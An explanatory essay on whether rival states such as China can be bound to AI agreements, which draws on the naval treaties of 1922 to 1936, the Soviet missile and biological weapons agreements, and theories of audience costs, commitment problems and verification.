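# Binding rival states to AI agreements while their political systems stay unchanged

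## What it means to bind a rival state

Governments that distrust one another have signed agreements limiting warships, missiles, nuclear exports and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These agreements often included a state whose form of government the others disliked but could not change. Scholars of international relations have long debated whether such agreements change what a rival does or only record what it already meant to do. The question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because the United States and China have begun to discuss the technology's dangers while competing to lead in it.

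The talks are based on the premise that the two political systems differ. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that a new dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump told other leaders that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

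Observers disagree about how much such talks can achieve. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst with a reputation as a China hawk, argues that Washington can safely hold back dangerous models only if China cannot exploit the delay, which requires either a verifiable treaty or a campaign to disrupt Chinese AI development. Robert Wright, who relays the argument in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, thinks a narrow deal between adversaries, modelled on Cold War arms control, will not be enough without deep economic and scientific contact. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that even a narrow deal is out of reach, because meaningful arms control is impossible while China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to stabilise.

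### Promises and their effects

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Accession means joining a treaty that other states have already made, often on negotiated conditions, as China did when it entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that has no legal force. One example is the agreement to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

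We can learn little about an agreement's effect from its legal form. Compliance is conduct that matches what the agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. Constraint is the part of compliance that the agreement caused. Suppose a treaty allows a navy ten battleships. A government that could only ever afford eight complies fully without being constrained. If a government would have built fourteen but stops at ten because of the treaty, the constraint amounts to four ships. Anyone negotiating with a rival wants constraint, but measuring it is difficult because it requires a judgement about what the state would otherwise have done.

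Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party complies, for example by counting missile silos in satellite photographs. Political convergence means a rival's domestic system becoming more like one's own, as when a one-party state introduces competitive elections. If binding promises required convergence, an AI agreement with China would have to wait for a change that no negotiator expects.

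### Why states keep agreements that nobody enforces

No court or police force can make the great powers keep their agreements, yet they keep many of them. Reciprocity explains part of this. Each side holds back because the other does, and expects that if it stops, the other will too. The theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) rests on that threat: once one side catches the other cheating, both return to the arms race they would have had without a deal and lose the money they were saving. The sums are large, since the world's militaries cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016.

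An agreement can also provide benefits that the other members can withhold from a violator, such as access to their markets or to civilian nuclear technology. Withholding these benefits is a more usable punishment than reciprocity because the punishing states don't have to abandon the limit themselves. For example, a country that wants cleaner air gains nothing by polluting in retaliation, but it can close its ports to a polluter's goods.

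Reputation works more slowly. A government that breaks a promise can expect harder terms the next time it wants something, though its partners may decide that it cheats on arms agreements but pays its debts, and keep trading with it as before. After some years, an agreement also gains defenders at home, such as exporters who sell under its rules or a ministry whose staff and budget exist to administer it. These groups can help keep a state in the agreement even without elections, as long as those in power listen to them.

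Of these four, only the domestic defenders can do much against a violation that outsiders never discover. The others depend on somebody finding out.

### Leaders who answer to few people

A familiar argument against trusting closed states is that their leaders are safe from punishment at home. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses, moment by moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down in public brings punishment at home, which political scientists call an audience cost, and this punishment grows as the crisis continues. Leaders who would lose a lot by retreating can therefore make threats that foreigners believe. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

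He was writing about threats in a crisis, but his argument is easily extended to treaties. If voters would punish a president for breaking a signed agreement, and nobody can punish a dictator for doing so, the dictator's commitment is less credible.

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, replied that most autocrats do not rule alone but depend on party officials, officers or relatives who can remove them. She likens a palace coup to the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all join in, and one who tries alone goes hungry when he could have caught rabbits. Officials who want the leader gone will act only if they can safely learn that enough others will act too. That depends on who controls the secret police and on whether officials would keep their posts after the leader fell. The danger of removal adds to the leader's credibility abroad only if foreigners can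 see it.

Weeks's leading example is the Soviet Union. The officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 acted only once they were certain of support from the KGB, the security service, and of majorities in the party's governing bodies. Nearly all top officials kept their jobs afterwards. In Argentina, members of the military junta ousted three of their own presidents between 1976 and 1983. By contrast, North Korea's Kim Il Sung once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of his Politburo, and outsiders had no reason to think that anyone could hold him to account. Weeks calls such regimes personalist. In her statistical tests on military disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in signalling resolve. The exceptions were personalist regimes, certain monarchies, and regimes too new or unstable for outsiders to read.

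Newly democratic states fall into that last group. On Weeks's reasoning, a rival that had just begun to hold free elections would make less credible promises for some years than a settled one-party state, because nobody could yet tell whether its new rules were real. Convergence might therefore make a rival's promises less credible before it made them more so. By her criteria, a one-party state can also become more personalist without any change in its constitution, if its leader takes personal control of the security services and of appointments.

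The argument about audience costs applies only partly to treaties. In Weeks's account, audiences punish a leader who backs down because the retreat damages the country's standing or reveals the leader's incompetence. A secret, advantageous breach of an arms limit does neither until somebody exposes it, and the generals who would have punished a public retreat may be the ones who proposed the breach. Voters may also care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it keeps an earlier promise. Audience costs therefore give some support to open promises under many kinds of government, but do little to prevent hidden cheating under any kind.

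### Power that shifts

Another reason for doubt is that states sometimes cannot commit themselves to keeping a settlement, and this would be true even if every government were elected. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to a costly fight. He gave this inability to commit as one reason rational leaders might still fail to reach such a settlement.

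Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. One is the rising state, whose power is growing relative to its partner's. Today the rising state could expect to win 30 by fighting, or 20 after losses, and its partner could expect 70, or 60 after losses. Any division that gives the rising state between 20 and 40 leaves both better off than a fight. Ten years later the odds have reversed, and the rising state could net 60 by fighting, so it has no reason to accept less. Its earlier promise to accept 40 permanently was therefore never believable, even if the leader who made it was sincere, and its partner may prefer to fight while it still has the better odds.

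Fearon described three such commitment problems: preventive war, pre-emptive attack where striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over things that themselves confer bargaining power. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism drives all three. One of his examples is Czechoslovakia in the Munich Crisis of 1938, where a territorial concession would change each side's strength in the next negotiation. Military technology also affects bargaining power, so a state that agrees to hold back may weaken its position in later negotiations.

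Elections do not affect this problem, but revisable terms ease it. Benefits that grow as the rising state grows also help, because they keep the agreement worth more to that state than leaving it.

### How likely must detection be?

Verification has to make detection likely enough that a government would expect to lose by cheating. Suppose a government gains *g* if it cheats without being caught. If the others catch it, it forfeits that gain and loses a further *L* through sanctions, lost trade or a renewed arms race. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected return on cheating is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, which is negative only when *p* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *L*).

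A state caught cheating sometimes keeps what it gained. Its expected return from cheating is then *g* − *pL*, where *g* is the gain, *p* is the probability of being caught, and *L* is the loss it suffers if caught. This return is negative only when *p* exceeds *g*/*L*.

| Gain compared with loss | Detection must exceed, if the cheater forfeits the gain | Detection must exceed, if the cheater keeps the gain |
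|---|---|---|
| *g* is a quarter of *L* | 20% | 25% |
| *g* is half of *L* | 33% | 50% |
| *g* equals *L* | 50% | 100%, so certain detection only makes cheating break even |
| *g* is three times *L* | 75% | no level is enough |
| *g* is nine times *L* | 90% | no level is enough |

In the right-hand column, the cheater gains more than it loses and can keep the gain, so even perfect detection does not deter cheating.

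Which column applies depends largely on breakout time, the time a state needs to gain a prohibited capability once it abandons the limit. If the other parties can detect the move and respond within that time, the cheater loses most of its gain. A half-built battleship gives a state little advantage if its rival starts building too, but technical knowledge is harder to take back.

Coe and Vaynman give a fuller version, in which a state invests in arms period after period and each attempt may fail. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, their condition for a deal that the monitoring state can police with its own intelligence alone is

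[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the weapon, τ the chance that outsiders detect an effort that has not yet succeeded, *S* the value the deal saves for the two sides together, *G* what the cheater gains by being armed, and *k* the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to win. With the invented values *S* = 20, *G* = 100 and *k* = 2, monitors must catch a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 59% if each has a 15% chance. A state that is good at the technology therefore needs much closer watching than one that is not. A limit of zero weapons also needs closer watching than a limit of a hundred, because the first few hidden weapons change the balance most.

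Their model also shows that the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting the forbidden weapon, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying. This seems to contradict the right-hand column of the table, but the table treats the loss *L* as fixed. In the model, the monitoring state pays for compliance out of what both sides save by not arming, and withdraws the payment when it detects cheating. With perfect monitoring, a cheater ends up exactly where it would have been without a deal, so the deal only has to be better than no deal. It remains to explain why states have refused the inspections that would make this possible.

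### What inspectors see besides

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections to verify compliance usually reveal other military information too. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out, what else it holds and how one might attack it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. When compliance can't be checked without exposing such secrets, no level of access meets both conditions, and the states keep arming.

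A country's form of government affects how much inspections reveal. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where the press is free and civilian firms own the relevant sites with one where the government controls the news and the army runs the factories. Foreigners learn little from inspecting the open country that they could not have read already. In the closed one, inspections may reveal the true state of the armed forces, the extent of corruption, or dissent within the army or the bureaucracy. A closed government may therefore refuse inspections even when it fully intends to comply.

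Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. At the time, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

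Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have opened up and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is persuasive, and captured tapes of Saddam's meetings support it. The second is less certain, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied by proof that he had disarmed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that parties to an agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with inspectors, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Iraq is a warning about that presumption, because it resisted inspectors even though it had disarmed.

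Democracies also hide military weaknesses. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to discover the "bareness of the cupboard".

The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology as well as the state. Warships need little inspection because they are large, distinctive and slow to build, but objects that are small, quickly made or similar to civilian equipment need a lot. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the observation that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. Inspections can be designed to reveal less. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. A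 neutral inspectorate could in principle report only on compliance, provided both sides trust it. For AI, the secrets at risk would be models, data and code, and Baker and colleagues require any scheme they consider to protect these from theft.

### Four questions for every case

The arguments so far suggest what to ask of any agreement with a rival.

- What did it limit? The answer sets the gain from cheating and the breakout time.
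- What could the other parties see, by their own means or by inspection, and what else would inspection have exposed?
- What did membership pay? Without some benefit that the others could withdraw, a caught cheater had little to lose.
- What happened when interests shifted? A state that keeps a limit while the limit suits it has shown compliance; constraint shows only when keeping the limit has become expensive.

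## Japan and the naval limits of 1922 to 1936

Japan, Britain and the United States fought on the same side in the First World War and then began to compete in building battleships. Japan planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers, which carried battleship guns on faster, more lightly armoured hulls. The United States had seven battleships and six battle cruisers under construction. Britain was short of money and was deciding whether to build more ships too. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to stop building and to scrap ships if the others did the same. The treaty they signed three months later gave Japan a lower limit than either rival.

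### The terms

The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in full in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), dealt mainly with capital ships, which it defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. It fixed the total capital-ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3.

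| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at the start | 18 (500,650 tons) | 22 (580,450 tons) | 10 (301,320 tons) |
| Long-term ceiling, capital ships | 525,000 tons | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons |
| Ceiling, aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons |

France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few named exceptions nobody could start one until November 1931. Some of the exceptions came out of hard bargaining. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. The final treaty allowed this, and it also let the United States finish two more ships and Britain build two. The signatories had to strip the first batch of condemned ships of their fighting equipment within six months of the treaty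 taking effect, and sink them, break them up or turn them into targets within eighteen.

The treaty ran until the end of 1936. Any party could end it then, or later, by giving two years' notice.

### Why Tokyo accepted three-fifths

The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907. Sadao Asada, in his chapter on Japan in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, traces its insistence on 70 rather than 60 per cent to war plans. Japanese staff officers had obtained an American plan and concluded that the US Navy would want at least a three-to-two superiority before it sent its main fleet across the Pacific. A 60 per cent ratio would give the Americans more than that margin, at 1.67 to 1, while 70 per cent would keep them below it, at 1.43 to 1.

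Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted 60 per cent all the same. In return he got a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific. The United States agreed to build no new bases or coastal defences in Guam or the Philippines. Britain agreed to the same for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa, the Kuriles and other outlying islands. Hawaii was exempt, as was Singapore, which lies west of the line the treaty drew. A fleet that has crossed an ocean is weaker than its tonnage suggests if it has no secure dockyard at the far end, so the freeze gave Japan much of the safety that the extra ten points would have provided. Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who concluded that the treaty protected both countries' home territories and gave Japan "an unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

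Kato was also concerned about money. He had designed the eight-eight fleet, yet he admitted to a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States, and a recession followed. Japan could therefore never have afforded some of the ships it gave up at Washington, and the treaty constrained it less than the cancelled programme suggests.

His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that America could turn its factories to building warships once a war began, so a poorer country needed to have its fleet ready in peacetime. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, onlookers saw him in tears, shouting that war with America had started.

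The American negotiators knew a good deal about Tokyo's position because a small codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese telegrams. The U.S. Army says the office decoded nearly 5,000 messages in a few months and discovered the lowest ratio Japan would accept, which Nedved (2023) notes was lower than the one its negotiators were asking for. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), an official history of the office, credits the decrypts with helping to push Japan to its minimum, but says that some translations arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed. The decrypts' effect may have been modest. On Asada's account, Kato Tomosaburo decided to accept Hughes's proposal as soon as he heard it. If so, the telegrams mostly gave Hughes the confidence to hold out for a ratio that Kato had already privately accepted.

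### Which limits Japan kept

Japan obeyed the rules on battleships. It abandoned the eight-eight fleet, scrapped finished and unfinished ships, and laid down no new capital ships while the limits lasted.

Japan's record on cruisers was worse. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could build. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Japan's *Myoko* class was originally designed exactly at the limit, but the naval staff then added torpedo tubes and living quarters that they knew would add 500 tonnes. The first ship completed was almost 1,500 tonnes heavier than the original design, at about 11,250 tons by the treaty's measure, and Japan declared the class compliant. Since the staff had knowingly added only a third of the excess, the rest looks more like bad estimating than deceit. For the *Mogami* class of the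 1930s, Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser* gives a reported figure of 8,500 tons and a real one of about 11,000. Neither source is scholarly, but both describe cruisers heavier than Japan declared.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each party had to tell the others when it laid down and completed a replacement capital ship or carrier, and to report the ship's displacement and dimensions. Beyond that, each navy relied on what it could observe or intercept. This was enough for battleships, because the treaty's replacement schedule assumed about three years between laying the keel and completing the ship, and nobody can hide a 35,000-ton hull for that long. Japan cheated on weight, which was the hardest quantity for its partners to measure. An observer could count a cruiser's turrets and estimate its length but could not weigh it, and although the British doubted the published figures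 for the *Mogami* class, they had no right to go aboard.

The gain was limited because the *Mogami* cruisers were unstable and their hulls cracked, so the navy had to rebuild them. Their later history better shows what a rival can prepare under a limit. After leaving the treaties, Japan replaced their 155-millimetre guns with 203-millimetre ones, turning light cruisers into heavy cruisers. A design that allows this swap shortens breakout time without breaking the rule on guns.

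Most of the competition that followed was legal. With battleships frozen, Japanese planners turned to large submarines and heavy cruisers to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before the main battle. They came to regard the heavy cruiser as a "semi-capital ship". The Washington ratio did not cover smaller warships, known as auxiliary vessels. By 1930 Japan had 74 per cent of American strength in these vessels overall and more than 80 per cent in heavy cruisers.

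The three powers tried to close this gap at Geneva in 1927 and failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. Japan's delegates had worked out a compromise with the British at 65 per cent for cruisers and destroyers, but the vice-minister in Tokyo, Osumi Mineo, ordered them to withdraw it.

### The coalition for restraint loses

Kato Tomosaburo wanted civilian navy ministers and a naval staff under the minister's control, but he had achieved neither when he died in August 1923. He had also reluctantly approved a revised defence policy that named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy of both the army and the navy.

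The treaty also led to armed opposition within Japan. The cuts hurt naval careers, and the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. On 15 May 1932, naval officers killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in a coup attempt. Three of the young officers involved in the attempt came from the classes most affected by the cuts.

Some in the navy ministry still supported the treaty. In 1928 a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo judged it "on the whole advantageous" to Japan, as Asada reports in Goldstein and Maurer. The committee reasoned that because Japan was so much weaker industrially, it was better off keeping the Americans and British to the 10:10:6 ratio than letting them build freely. But it also insisted on a 70 per cent ratio for auxiliary vessels, and the navy took that demand to the next conference, in London in 1930.

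According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the cabinet of Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi asked for 70 per cent in auxiliary vessels overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. It got about 70 per cent overall but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, though the Americans promised to delay three ships. The agreement allowed each side 52,700 tons of submarines. British codebreakers followed the argument between Tokyo and its delegates, and Aberystwyth University reproduces two of the telegrams, one in which the navy demanded firmness and a later one in which the delegation leaned towards compromise. Under the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the powers also agreed not to start any replacement battleships before the end of 1936.

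Kato Kanji, by now chief of the naval staff, tried to get the emperor to block the treaty. His supporters claimed that the cabinet had usurped the emperor's right of supreme command by overriding the staff's objections. The opposition Seiyukai party and right-wing groups repeated the accusation. Hamaguchi had told the navy that he would not change his mind even if it cost him his life. He won, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. In November a gunman shot him, and he later died of the wound.

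Weeks's argument about autocrats depends on powerful insiders punishing a leader who backs down in public. In Tokyo, the most dangerous insiders saw the treaty itself as backing down. Osumi, who became navy minister in 1933, forced out the senior officers who had supported naval limits. In December 1934 Japan gave notice to terminate the Washington Treaty, which expired on 31 December 1936.

Japan does not quite fit Fearon's theory, in which a rising state outgrows the terms it once accepted. The industrial gap that made the treaty a good bargain for Japan in 1928 remained in 1934, but the officers who had made that case had lost their posts. Japan's aims had also grown, as its seizure of Manchuria in 1931 showed, so the change of personnel cannot fully explain its decision to leave. Even so, a government increasingly influenced by men who hated the treaty kept to the battleship limits for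 two more years and left by the procedure the treaty provided.

### Did the treaty favour the side that left?

In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, urges the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing, and uses this case as a warning. It argues that the treaty helped whoever was willing to defect, because Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, while its former partners had planned their navies around limits Japan no longer recognised. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which reviews how AI agreements might end, calls the same treaty a relative success.

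R Street's chronology is too compressed. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, but it remained bound until the treaty lapsed for every party two years later. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to keep some limits on the size and guns of individual ships, but they dropped the ceilings on total tonnage and could exceed the remaining limits if a country outside the agreement did. On the expired treaty's three-year building schedule, a battleship that Japan started on the first permitted day would have been ready around the beginning of 1940, five years after Japan gave notice.

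The comparison also depends on what each side would have built without a treaty. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* argues that Japan would have run out of money first and then had to choose between accepting second rank and going to war. Kato Tomosaburo had told parliament much the same, and in 1927 the American admiral Hilary Jones warned the Japanese that his country would enforce the ratio through "a naval race backed by its unlimited wealth". If they were right, an open race would have left Japan with less than 60 per cent of American strength.

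Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, doubts that there would have been a race without the treaty. He argues that the treaty followed a political direction already set in all three countries, and cites Britain's 1919 rule that the services should budget on the assumption of no great war for ten years. John Maurer answers an earlier version of this argument in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer. Two British attempts at a naval deal with Washington failed in 1919, President-elect Warren Harding was calling for "a big navy" in December 1920, and that winter the British government reluctantly decided to compete. Maurer's argument is stronger for 1921, though no one can know whether Congress would have kept paying for battleships through the 1920s. If Costlow is right, R Street's case is even weaker, because the Americans would have had a small fleet anyway.

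R Street's argument is stronger for the 1930s. Goldstein and Maurer themselves write that the treaty regime kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough. But the treaty ceilings can explain only part of the slow rearmament. Until 1930 the United States could have built as many heavy cruisers as it liked, but it let Japan's heavy cruiser strength rise above 80 per cent of its own.

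The fortification freeze, which R Street does not mention, is better evidence for its view. After 1936, American shipyards could make up lost tonnage faster than Japan could add it. But Guam and the Philippines had gone nearly fifteen years without new defences, and the United States had only about five years to build them before Japan attacked in 1941.

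## The Soviet Union: missile limits kept, a biological weapons ban broken

The R Street Institute contrasts Japan, which left its naval treaty openly, with the Soviet Union, which stayed in a treaty and broke it in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germ weapons, on 10 April 1972, and then built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. R Street does not mention the two agreements on nuclear missiles and the defences against them that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and President Richard Nixon signed on 26 May that year. The Soviet Union kept most of its promises in those agreements.

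One party ruled the Soviet Union throughout, without competitive elections or independent courts, and Brezhnev led the country until he died in 1982. The form of government therefore cannot explain why Moscow kept the missile limits but broke the biological weapons ban. The explanation must lie in the weapons, the terms of the agreements, or what Soviet leaders believed about the Americans.

### The agreements of 1972

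The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Each side could defend two sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, and in 1974 the limit was cut to one site. The negotiators feared that a country with strong defences might risk striking first, and that its rival would build more missiles to overcome those defences.

The other missile agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it, froze the number of launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,600, most of them underground silos. The Soviet navy could have up to 950 launch tubes on 62 modern submarines, but the Soviet Union had to scrap an older launcher for every tube above 740.

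Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification. Vaccine makers and hospital laboratories handle many of the germs that could be used in weapons, so whether a laboratory breaks the ban depends on its purpose as well as on what it holds.

### Counting silos from space

The missile agreements gave neither side a right to visit the other's bases. They relied on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote instruments. This method worked well for silos, which took more than a year to build. Satellites could photograph each stage as crews dug a deep shaft, poured concrete, laid a heavy road and fenced the site. American satellites of the time sent their film down in capsules that aircraft caught in mid-air, so analysts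 might wait weeks for a picture, but this delay did little harm because construction took so much longer.

Submarines were easy to count in port, though hard to find at sea. Soviet yards assembled them under cover, then finished them in open water, where analysts could identify the class and count the missile hatches. Satellites could also confirm that old launchers had been removed. The two sides agreed on procedures for wrecking a silo and leaving the remains uncovered long enough for the other side to photograph them.

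The negotiators set limits that satellite photographs could verify. They capped launchers rather than missiles, because spare missiles could be hidden in a warehouse, and left out warheads, because photographs can't show how many are under a missile's nose cone. Both agreements also banned interference with the other side's satellites and deliberate concealment that would hinder them. Without those clauses, a government could legally have hidden a building site under a roof.

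Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body of American and Soviet officials that met in private. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the United States usually raised the questions, most of which concerned gaps or unclear points in the ABM Treaty. The two governments filled these gaps with agreed statements, for example on what counted as testing a radar or missile "in ABM mode". Moscow also objected to the shelters that American crews had put over some silos during construction, and the Americans changed them.

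In one dispute, the Soviet Union had clearly breached the agreement. By early 1976 it was sending new missile submarines to sea faster than it was scrapping the old launchers they replaced. Soviet officials admitted in the commission that they had missed the deadline for scrapping 41 launchers. They agreed to start no more sea trials until those launchers were scrapped, and finished scrapping them by June.

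The navy later made a larger sacrifice to stay under the ceiling. From the late 1970s, as newer submarines arrived, it cut the missile sections out of Yankee-class submarines, some little more than ten years old. Without a limit, it probably wouldn't have disarmed them so early, though some would have retired soon anyway. SALT I had expired by then, and its successor, SALT II, never entered into force. Both governments had only said that they would keep observing the old limits.

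### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty also allowed countries to build new early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward. A large radar deep inside a country could help guide interceptors against incoming warheads. Radars of this size take years to build, while interceptors are quicker to produce, so a government that already had the radars could build a nationwide defence soon after abandoning the treaty. The restriction on radars therefore lengthened breakout time.

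In 1983 American satellites photographed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from the CIA's files, gives its dimensions as 479 feet by 288. The radar stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed northeast across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed.

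Soviet officials knew that the radar broke the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in a note of December 1986 that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added in the note, which George Washington University has published, that the Americans were disputing the "numerous explanations" Moscow had given them. In public, his government accused the United States instead. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet paper from the same university collection, criticizes a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, which was also outside the permitted area on the Soviet reading of the treaty.

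Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, stopped construction of the radar in 1987 and then looked for a way to avoid demolishing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that his officials offered to take it down if the Americans promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. They transferred the site to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and one ambassador told the newspaper that the dispute had become "very much a matter of 'face'" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). Some Americans also wanted a dignified way out. The U.S. Department of State's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggests letting the Soviets salvage part of their investment and issuing a joint statement on the treaty.

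The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued that public accusations only hardened Moscow's position, and that the Standing Consultative Commission should settle the matter quietly. But the United States had already been asking for the radar's removal there and elsewhere for more than five years, according to an August 1988 statement in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (1988). Washington increased the pressure that month, declaring new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" while the radar stood and saying it might call the radar a material breach, a legal step towards ending the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

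Gorbachev badly wanted a treaty cutting long-range weapons, and in September 1989 he promised to remove the radar without conditions. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar, placed inland for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A month later he told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Some officials, apparently in the military, complained that he was forgetting Soviet interests (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Workers began taking the radar apart in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

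Nobody can hide a building thirty storeys high, so the Soviet leaders who approved the radar must have expected the Americans to find it. They went ahead because the likely punishment was small. Washington could not retaliate in kind without damaging a treaty it wanted to keep, and for several years it did little except complain. Moscow admitted the violation six years after the Americans detected the radar, and tore the radar down once it was holding up something Moscow wanted more.

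### Inspectors at the factory gate

For decades Soviet leaders rejected on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the facilities an agreement covers. They considered it a form of spying. Gorbachev accepted limited inspections in a 1986 European agreement on observing military exercises. The INF Treaty, which he signed with President Ronald Reagan in December 1987, allowed much more extensive ones.

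The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not count these missiles the way they counted silos, because the main Soviet model, the SS-20, travelled on a truck that could move about in a forest. A ban was easier to check than a ceiling would have been, since a single missile found after the deadline would prove a breach.

Verification began with an exchange of data. Each government listed the number and location of its missiles, launchers and support sites, with photographs and site plans, and promised updates every six months. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the figures. They also watched crews burn, blow up or crush the missiles. Afterwards, each side could make up to twenty short-notice visits a year to current and former sites, a limit that later fell. Once inspectors named a site, their hosts had nine hours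 to get them there.

Factories needed a separate arrangement. The plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to stop to be measured. The inspectors could also X-ray part of a missile inside its canister, which was enough to tell the two models apart. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket plant in Utah in the same way.

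In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it held SS-23 missiles, a banned type that the Soviet Union had quietly supplied before the treaty and left out of its data. Even so, by the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 destroyed by the United States, and had let foreign officers watch. The treaty let both countries keep the nuclear explosives from the warheads.

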